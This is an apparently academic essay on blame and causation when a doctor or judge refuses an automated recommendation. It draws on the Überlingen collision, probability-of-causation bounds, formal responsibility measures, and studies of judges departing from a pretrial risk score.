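The doctor is in a moral crumple zone if she gets more blame than her control over the decision justifies. For example, she might have seen only "drug A", with no risks listed, after 60 false warnings that morning, yet the hospital's records may show only that she refused the recommendation and the patient died. Elish describes how people misplace blame but does not offer a way to measure how much an operator deserves. If the doctor had seen both risks and had plenty of time, blaming her for a careless refusal would not be misplaced.

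### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep control of decisions to use lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control from one person's decisions to groups of people and machines.

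The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One example of a failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well until it failed on a photograph of a husky in the snow.

The doctor's power to refuse can help a hospital meet this condition. Her treatment responds to a fact the system missed when she notices the unrecorded drug reaction, but if she gives drug B out of habit, her patients get the same drug whatever the facts are. Giving someone the last word is therefore not enough to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

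The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold that person responsible for its effects. The condition may not be met when, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commanders who accept that responsibility overestimate the weapon.

The same failure can lead to bad refusals. The developer's engineers know that the system is reliable, but they and the doctor both regard treatment as her responsibility, and nobody tells her how reliable the system is. She therefore refuses its recommendation, and the patient gets the worse drug.

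Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who can override a collision-avoidance system. A pilot should check beforehand that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, and he may be responsible for a later accident if he doesn't. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a duty not to make his check impossible or unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a doctor should learn how a new system performs before she uses it on a patient, and her hospital should give her the performance figures and time to study them.

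### What an adviser owes

Dr Thomas gave Rena Truman good advice, but he also owed her an explanation of the danger of refusing it. Developers and hospitals similarly owe doctors both a correct automated recommendation and an explanation of the danger of refusing it.

A doctor needs to know how often a diagnostic system is wrong, and in which direction. Matthias describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took less care to prevent false alarms. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. A doctor who knows this can reasonably question a positive result, but she needs a much better reason to dismiss a negative one. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly stating its dangers in the manual.

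She also needs reasons that she can check. For the two drugs, a useful screen might show the risks of 6% and 10%, the number of patients behind each figure, and the words "no earlier reaction on record", which would take her a second to read. If she knew about the reaction, she would see that it was missing from the system's data. If she knew of no reaction, she would have one less reason to refuse.

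Finally, serious warnings must stand out from false alarms. Suppose a system issues 200 warnings about prescriptions in a month, and 19 are correct. A doctor who dismisses one at random will be right more than 90% of the time, and checking them all at three minutes each would take ten hours. Now suppose the developer could have marked 30 of them as urgent, and 15 of those were correct. Checking the urgent ones would take an hour and a half and would catch most of the real dangers. If all 200 instead appear in the same red box, the developer shares the blame when a doctor dismisses one of the 15.

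Advisers must also avoid making their advice too persuasive. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulator to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend design features that make people stop and reflect on a system's advice. A hospital could also use such a prompt before a doctor refuses a recommendation, for example by asking her what she knows that the system does not.

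A refusal is at least partly the adviser's fault if the adviser could have supplied something the doctor needed, the doctor was not to blame for lacking it, and she would have followed the recommendation if she had had it. All three conditions hold for a doctor who saw only "drug A" but would have prescribed it if she had seen the two risks. They do not all hold for a doctor who never looks at the screen, because nothing on it would have changed her mind. But if she stopped looking because of hundreds of false alarms, the developer is partly responsible for that habit.

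### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one is told to climb and the other to descend.

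Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed what happened in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Times are in UTC.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises "climb, climb" as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises "descend, descend", and the crew obeys |
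| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the controller's instruction conflicted with the TCAS advisory. Three seconds after the first advisory, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that it was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Learmount, an aviation journalist, suggests that the controller's second instruction may have confirmed their decision to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and he told them that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

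The two crews' manuals gave different guidance. The Boeing operator's manual told pilots to obey an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre against it. They could disregard it only if they had identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change course. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it told pilots to get contact with the other aircraft before following one. Elsewhere it described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev's had trained only in the classroom and aboard an aircraft on the ground.

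The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against TCAS advice. It also identified underlying causes. International and national rules on TCAS, and manufacturers' and airlines' instructions, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The air traffic company's managers had for years tolerated leaving one controller to work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the investigators criticised everyone involved except the Boeing's pilots.

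German law bars such investigations from assigning blame or liability, but courts later did. In 2006, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable because it had left control of the airspace to the Swiss company Skyguide without a valid legal basis. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. A man who had lost his family in the collision had killed the controller in 2004.

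Since 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures have required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. According to the investigation report of May 2004, the rule has to be this strict because a crew that stops to consult the controller may run out of time, and because TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, but this protected nobody because the other crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised.

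The Tupolev's crew bears some responsibility. Its manual prohibited the descent, and the copilot twice pointed out the advice to climb. But the crew had 36 seconds between the first advisory and the collision, while regulators, manufacturers and airlines had years to decide which advice should take precedence. They left the hardest part of that decision to the crew, so they deserve a larger share of the blame.

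A clear rule also makes later refusals harder to excuse. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally after a controller's clearance put them on converging paths. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators found that one crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. Unlike the Tupolev's crew, those pilots could not say that the international rules had left it unclear whether TCAS or the controller took precedence.

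### Knowing when to trust the system

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that people expect doctors to know when to trust an AI system and when not to, and that this is more than a human can do. To meet that expectation in the example of 1,000 choices, the doctor would have to follow the system in all 180 disagreements where it was right and refuse in all 80 where she was. She would then be right 980 times, far more often than either she or the system would be alone.

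The person who decides whether to follow a recommendation can also expect criticism whichever way she errs. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate system that classifies it as benign. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. If the system had been right and the radiologist had refused its advice, people might have blamed him for refusing. Matthias goes further and argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over her.

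That goes too far in the case of the two drugs. The doctor cannot check every calculation behind the 6%, but she can notice a drug reaction missing from the record. She can also keep a record of her refusals and stop making the kinds that usually lead to worse results. The argument shows that a hospital should not expect her to be right every time she disagrees, but the hospital can still expect her to look at the screen and to have a reason for refusing.

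### Real control and diluted blame

Critics of this view can point to a doctor who understood both risks, had ten minutes to decide and gave drug B because she disliked taking advice from a computer. Defenders of the view should concede that blaming the developer for her patient's death would be absurd. They hold that responsibility goes with control, so they should hold the doctor responsible when she has real control.

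Someone who arranges a choice is not necessarily responsible for everything that follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's judgement that the captain is responsible in Williams's story of Jim, because the threat to the captives comes from him. A hospital that gives a doctor one minute to choose between drugs has made her decision harder, but the threat to the patient comes from the illness. The hospital is responsible for rushing her, and for the death only if she would probably have chosen drug A with more time.

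Another objection is that when many people share the blame, none of them may feel it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to tell what any one of them was responsible for.

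Institutions can reduce this problem by giving named people specific duties before anything goes wrong. One person might approve what the screen displays, another set the time allowed for each decision, and a third tell doctors when the system's accuracy changes. Each would answer for a particular failure, and the doctor would still answer for her choice. Saying only that "the system failed" would not require anyone to change anything.

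### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Sometimes a patient dies even though everyone did their job. Lang and colleagues propose that doctors, medical institutions, programmers and the companies that employ them should then voluntarily share responsibility, even though none of them is strictly to blame. They reject the search for one person to bear all of it.

In the case of the doctor whose records were out of date, the hospital might compensate the family, the developer might begin reporting changes in the system's accuracy, and the doctor might explain her decision to the family herself. They could do all this without admitting fault. Taking responsibility in this way differs from the outcome responsibility that Honoré and Adams describe, which a person has whether or not she accepts it.

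The obvious weakness is that no one has to volunteer to take responsibility. A conscientious doctor may feel she must accept it while a company's lawyers advise the company to admit nothing, which would put her back in the moral crumple zone. A hospital could prevent this if, before the first patient is treated, its contract with the developer specified what each of them will do after a death that is nobody's fault.

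## Whether the refusal caused the loss

The doctor gave drug B and her patient died. We can say her refusal caused his death only if we know he would have lived on drug A. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act.

Nobody can run the test directly, because the patient received only one of the drugs. The death rates for the two drugs give only a range for the probability that the other drug would have saved him. If 10% of patients like him die on drug B, which he received, and 6% die on drug A, that probability is between 40% and 100%.

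### Where the range comes from

If 1,000 patients like him took drug B, about 100 would die. If the same patients took drug A instead, about 60 would die. These figures don't show how many patients would die whichever drug they took. It could be as many as all 60 who would die on drug A, in which case drug A would have saved the other 40 of the 100 who died on drug B. It could also be none, in which case drug A would have saved all 100.

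| | Greatest overlap | Deaths on the two drugs unrelated | No overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would die on either drug | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Would die only on drug B | 40 | 94 | 100 |
| Would die only on drug A | 0 | 54 | 60 |
| Would survive on either drug | 900 | 846 | 840 |
| Chance that drug A would have saved a patient who died on drug B | 40% | 94% | 100% |

A clinical trial would find the same two death rates in all three cases, so even a perfect trial could not show which is true. Statisticians call the figure in the bottom row the probability of necessity. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) defines it as:

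PN = P(Y_x′ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Here X = 1 means that the patient received drug B, Y = 1 means that he died, and Y_x′ = 0 means that he would have survived on drug A. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest limits that data can place on quantities of this kind. If a is the risk of death on drug A and b the risk on drug B, the limits are:

(b − a) / b ≤ PN ≤ (1 − a) / b

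A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. For the two drugs, the lower limit is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40. The upper limit is 0.94 / 0.10 = 9.4, which counts as 1.

The probability is exactly 40% if drug A never kills anyone whom drug B would have saved. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, calls this the no-prevention assumption. The assumption is doubtful here, because people who have reacted badly to drug A are more likely to die on it than on drug B. The true figure is therefore probably above 40%, but the two risks don't show how far above.

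The range also holds only if the risks of 6% and 10% apply to this patient. They don't if the doctor chose drug B because of something that changed the patient's risks. Suppose the patient had the unrecorded reaction, so that his risk on drug A was 20%. Of 1,000 patients like him, 100 would die on drug B and 200 on drug A. All of those 100 might have died on drug A too, or none of them might have, so the probability that drug A would have saved him is anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the refusal may have caused his death even though it was justified.

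### More likely than not

In an ordinary negligence claim, a common-law court asks whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose the doctor gave drug B out of habit and a court accepts that this was careless. If the court uses the lower limit of 40% for the probability that the refusal caused the death, the patient's family loses, and so do the families of the other 99 patients who died after similar refusals. At that probability, the refusals caused about 40 of the 100 deaths, but none of the families receives damages.

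A court that assumed the deaths on the two drugs were unrelated would use 94%, and all 100 families would win. The doctors would then pay for 100 deaths, although 60 patients would have died if the doctors had followed the recommendation. Even a court that always used the lower limit would treat similar cases very differently, because the limit passes 50% only when the death rate on drug B is more than twice the rate on drug A. If 11% of patients died on drug B, no family would win, but if 13% died, every family would.

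Some courts treat the lost chance of a better result as a harm in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when he had a 37.5% chance of survival. He would probably have died anyway, but the state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for his death. English courts have been less willing to do this. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

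The doctrine compensates for small losses of chance, but it may not compensate enough. Giving drug B reduced the patient's chance of survival by four percentage points, from 94% to 90%. If a court awarded each of the 100 bereaved families 4% of full damages, the doctors would pay the equivalent of full damages for four deaths, although their refusals caused 40. To make up the difference, the court would also have to compensate the 900 patients who survived, even though most of them would say they had lost nothing.

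Awarding each bereaved family 40% of the damages would produce the right total. The 40% is the lower limit of the probability that the refusal caused the death, not the drop in the chance of survival. This is a sensible way for an insurer to settle many similar claims. It is less satisfactory for any one family, because 40% is too little if the patient would have lived on drug A and too much if the patient would have died anyway.

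### When two people refuse

The but-for test has a different problem when more than one person refuses. Suppose a hospital gives drug A only if two doctors approve it. Both refuse, so the patient gets drug B and dies, though drug A would have saved him. Neither doctor's refusal passes the test, because the other's alone would have kept the patient from getting drug A. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither doctor had anything to do with his death.

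Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with cases like this by counting how many other things would have to change before a person's act became decisive. If N is the smallest number of changes needed, then:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

If one doctor had approved drug A, the other's refusal would have been decisive. N is therefore 1 for each of them, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the hospital instead gave drug A unless both doctors refused it, either doctor could have saved the patient by approving it, so N would be 0 and each would have a degree of 1. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide the damages.

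Chockler and Halpern also apply the formula to elections. If a candidate wins 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to change sides before one more vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. The same would be true of a committee that voted to refuse a recommendation. A member could reduce her degree of responsibility by persuading colleagues to make the same mistake, which makes the formula a poor guide to blame.

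The formula assumes that everyone knows the facts. When a person acts without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define her degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility, given her beliefs before she acted. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If they all thought each rifle was equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

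The doctor with the two drugs is in a similar position. Before she acts, the probability that her patient is someone who would die on drug B but live on drug A is between 4% and 10%. After he dies, it is between 40% and 100%. If she is responsible for a death only when drug A would have prevented it, her expected degree of responsibility becomes ten times larger after the death, although her decision is the same. A committee judging her decision should use the earlier range.

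### How much the refusal raised the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by how much a person's act raised the probability of harm:

δ = max(0, P(harm if she does this) − P(harm if she does the alternative))

Using the system's figures, the doctor's refusal scores 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. If she reasonably believed that drug B carried only a 5% risk, the difference is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, which is negative, so her score is 0. Neither score depends on whether the patient died, so the formula fits the view that identical refusals deserve equal blame.

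Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce the score if the alternative would have cost the person more. They imagine that Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain when it was avoidable, but few people would blame him. The reduced score is:

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is now a number chosen by whoever is judging, and a larger N makes the cost matter less. If giving drug A would have cost the doctor 5 and N is 10, her score falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Costs can include effort, time and emotional strain, so a doctor who hated taking advice from a computer could claim a lower score, though whoever judges her can make the reduction negligible by choosing a large N.

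A score of 0.04 may seem low for a decision that may have killed someone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem in which fishermen together exhaust a stock of fish, although each has little effect. They suggest that people also judge the group as if it were a single agent. If 1,000 doctors all follow the recommendation, the chance that more than 80 of their patients will die is less than 1%. If they all refuse it, the chance is about 98%. The group's score for more than 80 deaths is therefore close to 1, even though each doctor has almost no effect on whether that happens.

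### Which beliefs should count

The doctor's score falls from 0.04 to 0 if she believed that drug B carried a 5% risk. If any sincere belief counted, she could avoid blame by never looking at the screen.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the manufacturer's warning about heart conditions. A patient with a heart condition dies. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning, rather than the ones he had. Chockler and Halpern describe a lawyer making a similar argument about a doctor who should have checked a patient's blood pressure.

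By that standard, the doctor scores 0 if she took the 5% from a large, well-run trial that the developer had overlooked, and 0.04 if she guessed it and ignored the figures on the screen. If the screen showed only "drug A" and she had no time to look up the figures, she should still have thought drug B at least slightly more dangerous, unless she had reason to doubt the system.

Blame therefore depends on what a careful doctor would have believed, given the information she had or could have found in time. Most disputes about a refusal will be about whether an estimate such as the 5% was reasonable, which the formula can't be used to determine.

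### Comparing the doctor with herself

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt this approach to a system that decides some cases itself and passes the ones it is unsure about to a person. They compare this with a person deciding every case alone, and treat using the system as blameworthy only to the extent that it makes errors more likely. They reduce the blame if the system also saves time or money.

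They then assign responsibility for individual errors. An error is "inevitable" if the person would also have made it when deciding alone, and "avoidable" otherwise. They hold the person responsible for an inevitable error if the system passed the case to her. They hold the system, and whoever designed its rule for passing on cases, responsible for all other errors.

Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using a weaker image-recognition program as the system and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The combination made 158 errors. In 73 of these cases the stand-in for the doctor would have been right, and in 83 it would also have been wrong but the system never passed the case on. A doctor would have been responsible for only the other two errors. The trial involved no real doctors, so it does not show how people respond to a recommendation.

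The definitions have odd consequences when a person rejects a correct recommendation. Suppose the system correctly prefers drug A but is unsure, so it passes the case to the doctor, who gives drug B. If she would also have given drug B without the system, the error is "inevitable" under the definitions and she is responsible. Holding her responsible seems right, but "inevitable" does not fit an error she could have avoided by accepting the recommendation.

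Now suppose she would have chosen drug A if left alone, but gave drug B because she resented being told what to do. Under the definitions, this error is "avoidable", so the system and its designers are responsible for it, even though the system was right. Qi and colleagues seem not to have intended this. They describe avoidable errors as ones the system could have prevented by asking for help, and their conclusion allows that a person may be responsible for an avoidable error. To cover refusals, the definitions would also need to compare the result with what would have happened if she had accepted the recommendation.

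Comparing the doctor's results only with how she would have done alone can also hide the errors her refusals added. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, a doctor who refused in a random half of the disagreements made about 50 fewer errors than she would have made alone, so nobody is blameworthy on this approach. But she made about 50 more than she would have made by always following the system.

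### Contribution over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes to a long series of decisions. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two drugs, entropy is 0 bits if everyone knows which one the doctor will give, and 1 bit if each is equally likely. When a system recommends and a person decides, their formula is:

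Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the final action Z, and H(Z|Y) is its remaining entropy given the system's output Y.

Suppose the system recommends each drug for half of the patients, and the doctor refuses one recommendation in ten, whichever drug it is for. She also gives each drug half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice 90% of the time, and the remaining entropy is:

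H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her responsibility is therefore 47%. It would be 0% if she always followed the system's recommendations or always did the opposite, because anyone could then predict her choices perfectly from the recommendations. It would be 100% if her choices had no connection with them. The formula measures how independent she is of the system, not whether her refusals help or harm anyone.

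*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated figure with how people behaved and felt. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective. An automated system helped them by showing a red or green light. The researchers made defective and intact items harder to tell apart for half of the students. Every student worked with both a weaker system, right about 69% of the time, and a stronger one, right about 87% of the time.

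The calculated figure is how much responsibility a person would have if they made the best possible use of the light. The measured figure comes from what the students did. The felt figure comes from the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
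| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students took on about as much responsibility as they should have with the weaker system, but too much with the stronger one. The gap was largest for those with the harder task, who should have relied on the light for almost every decision. They felt the least responsible of any group, so they seem to have noticed that their decisions depended mostly on the system, but they still relied on it too little.

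A second experiment gave 30 other students the harder task and found almost the same gap, with a calculated figure of 12% and a measured one of 43%. The same students also used a system that could distinguish the items equally well, but that its designers had set to avoid missing defects even if it raised many false alarms. With this system, the calculated figure rose from 12% to 73%, the measured one from 43% to 85%, and the felt one from 2.3 to 4.2. A person can therefore have good reason to refuse a capable system more often if its designers weighed the possible mistakes differently than she does.

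In both experiments, students' feelings of responsibility closely followed how much they had contributed. However, their opinion of the system's ability explained more of those feelings than their measured contribution did. The participants were mostly engineering students judging rectangles for small rewards, so doctors responsible for patients may feel differently.

The measure is an average over many decisions and should not be used to judge a single one. The doctor who refuses one recommendation in ten has a responsibility of 47% over the whole series, including the nine in ten cases in which she agrees. In the case where she gave drug B and the patient died, she alone determined which drug he received, so it would be wrong to tell his family that she was 47% responsible. Douer and Meyer designed the measure for planning systems, and it assumes that neither the person nor the system changes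 over time.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor alerts an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right more than 99.9% of the time, so the cheapest policy is to obey it even when the operator has doubts. An operator who follows that policy has a calculated responsibility of zero. In one scenario, the operator instead doubts a correct alert and spends 15 minutes checking the tank, which costs the factory 750 shekels. The calculated zero does not apply to him, because he caused the delay by departing from the policy.

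### Choosing a baseline

How much a refusal raised the risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose there was also a third drug with a risk of 3%, which nobody recommended, and that 30% of patients die without treatment.

| Alternative to giving drug B | Risk of death | Effect of giving drug B instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following the recommendation (drug A) | 6% | Raises the risk by 4 points |
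| What she would have done without the system (drug B) | 10% | None |
| The third drug | 3% | Raises the risk by 7 points |
| No treatment | 30% | Lowers the risk by 20 points |

All four comparisons are accurate, but they serve different purposes. A hospital deciding whether the system has improved its treatment should compare the doctor's results with those she would have had without the system. To judge the refusal, the hospital should compare drug B with drug A, because she could have given drug A but turned it down.

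Giving drug B instead of drug A caused just as many extra deaths last year, when drug B was the normal treatment and the hospital had not yet bought the system. The doctor might object that nobody accused her of causing deaths then. As in the ventilator case, the recommendation changed what she knew, and so how far she is to blame, but not the effect of her choice.

The same distinction explains why the third drug matters less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with every available alternative and use the highest score. If the third drug counted as an alternative, the doctor's score would rise to 0.07, and even a doctor who followed the recommendation would score 0.03. Those scores would be fair only if the doctors should have known about the third drug.

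People's ideas of what is normal also influence the choice, as both Hart and Honoré and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, observed. A refusal will stand out more as the cause of a death in a hospital where doctors nearly always follow the system than in one where most still give drug B. An investigator can guard against this by stating the alternative before assessing the refusal.

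### What data would narrow the range

A larger trial would make the 6% and 10% more precise, but the range would still be close to 40% to 100%. Tian and Pearl show that combining a trial with records of ordinary treatment can narrow it. Suppose a trial finds that 60 in 1,000 patients die on drug A. In a hospital with 1,000 similar patients, doctors give drug A to 500, of whom 45 die, and drug B to the other 500, of whom 60 die. If all 1,000 had received drug A, about 60 would have died. That total includes the 45 who did die on drug A, so only about 15 of the patients given drug B would have died on drug A. Drug A would therefore have saved at least 45 of the 60 who died on drug B, which raises the lower limit to 75%.

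Kuroki shows that information about individual patients can also help. Suppose half of the patients have a genetic marker. With the marker, 2% die on drug A and 18% on drug B. Without it, 10% die on drug A and 2% on drug B. The averages are still 6% and 10%, but if a patient with the marker died on drug B, the probability that drug A would have saved him is at least 89%. For a patient without the marker, the range widens to between 0% and 100%. (A hospital that knew about the marker should also stop recommending drug A to everyone.)

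Knowing how the patient died can be just as useful. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that Tian and Pearl's limits assume nothing about the causal structure, so medical knowledge can tighten them. Suppose 30 of the 100 deaths on drug B are from strokes that neither drug affects. Those patients would also have died on drug A, so the refusal did not cause their deaths. That leaves 70 other deaths on drug B and 30 on drug A, so drug A would have saved at least 40 of the 70, or 57%. A post-mortem could therefore determine whether a family can show that the refusal more likely than not caused the death.

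None of this would show what the doctor would have done without the system. The hospital could find out by asking doctors to record a provisional choice before they see the recommendation. If she had already written "drug B", she did not choose it in reaction to the recommendation. If she had written "drug A" and then changed her mind, the hospital could ask her why.

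## Whether people who refuse do better or worse than the system

In the example of the two drugs, refusing the recommendation leads to about four more deaths per hundred patients, but only because the example stipulates the risks. Whether real refusals do harm is an empirical question, and the answer affects how suspicious a hospital should be of a doctor who refuses. She needs a good reason to depart from the system's advice if most refusals make things worse, but a hospital that discourages refusals is putting its patients at risk if most make things better.

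### People against formulas

Researchers have compared professionals with formulas since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. To predict how each man would do, he counted how many of 21 facts about him were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

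By 1954, when Meehl published his review, about 20 studies had compared professionals' predictions with a formula's, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. Grove and Meehl later summarised an analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They counted a win for either side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the professionals won in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made almost no difference, and the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common.

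This record led Meehl and Dawes to call it unethical to ignore a good formula, but it does not show that refusals do harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, the doctor was right less often than the system, yet she could do better than it by refusing its recommendations only where she had information it lacked. A study in which she made all 1,000 choices alone would show only that the system was more accurate than she was. To learn whether refusals help or harm, researchers have to study people who saw a recommendation and could reject it.

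### Judges who depart from a risk score

American judges routinely refuse automated recommendations when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of being arrested for a new crime. It recommended detaining those with the highest new-crime score, about 16% of the total, and releasing the rest. The judges refused 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

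A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is equally good at judging risk, because she releases more defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Since the number released is the same, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants were released.

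About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone. Among the people the judges did release, the figure was 15.9%. So the defendants they kept in jail were, on average, safer than the ones they let out. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.)

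### Results that nobody sees

The comparison has to overcome a serious obstacle. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime in the city, so nobody knows what he would have done if the judge had released him. Suppose that a judge and an algorithm would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants, with these invented results:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
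| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 700 | 84 |
| Only the judge | 100 | 36 |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither | 100 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%. The algorithm would have released 100 people whom the judge detained. Its rate would be 84 out of 800 (10.5%) if none of them committed misconduct and 184 out of 800 (23%) if all of them did. The records alone therefore cannot show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

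Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which results anyone can see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, explain why it is unsafe to assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. The judge may have detained someone because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, and that person may have been more dangerous than his score suggested.

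Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If Angelova and colleagues had made no assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' results show what happens when the court releases people whom a strict judge would have detained. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They did this separately for defendants below each risk score.

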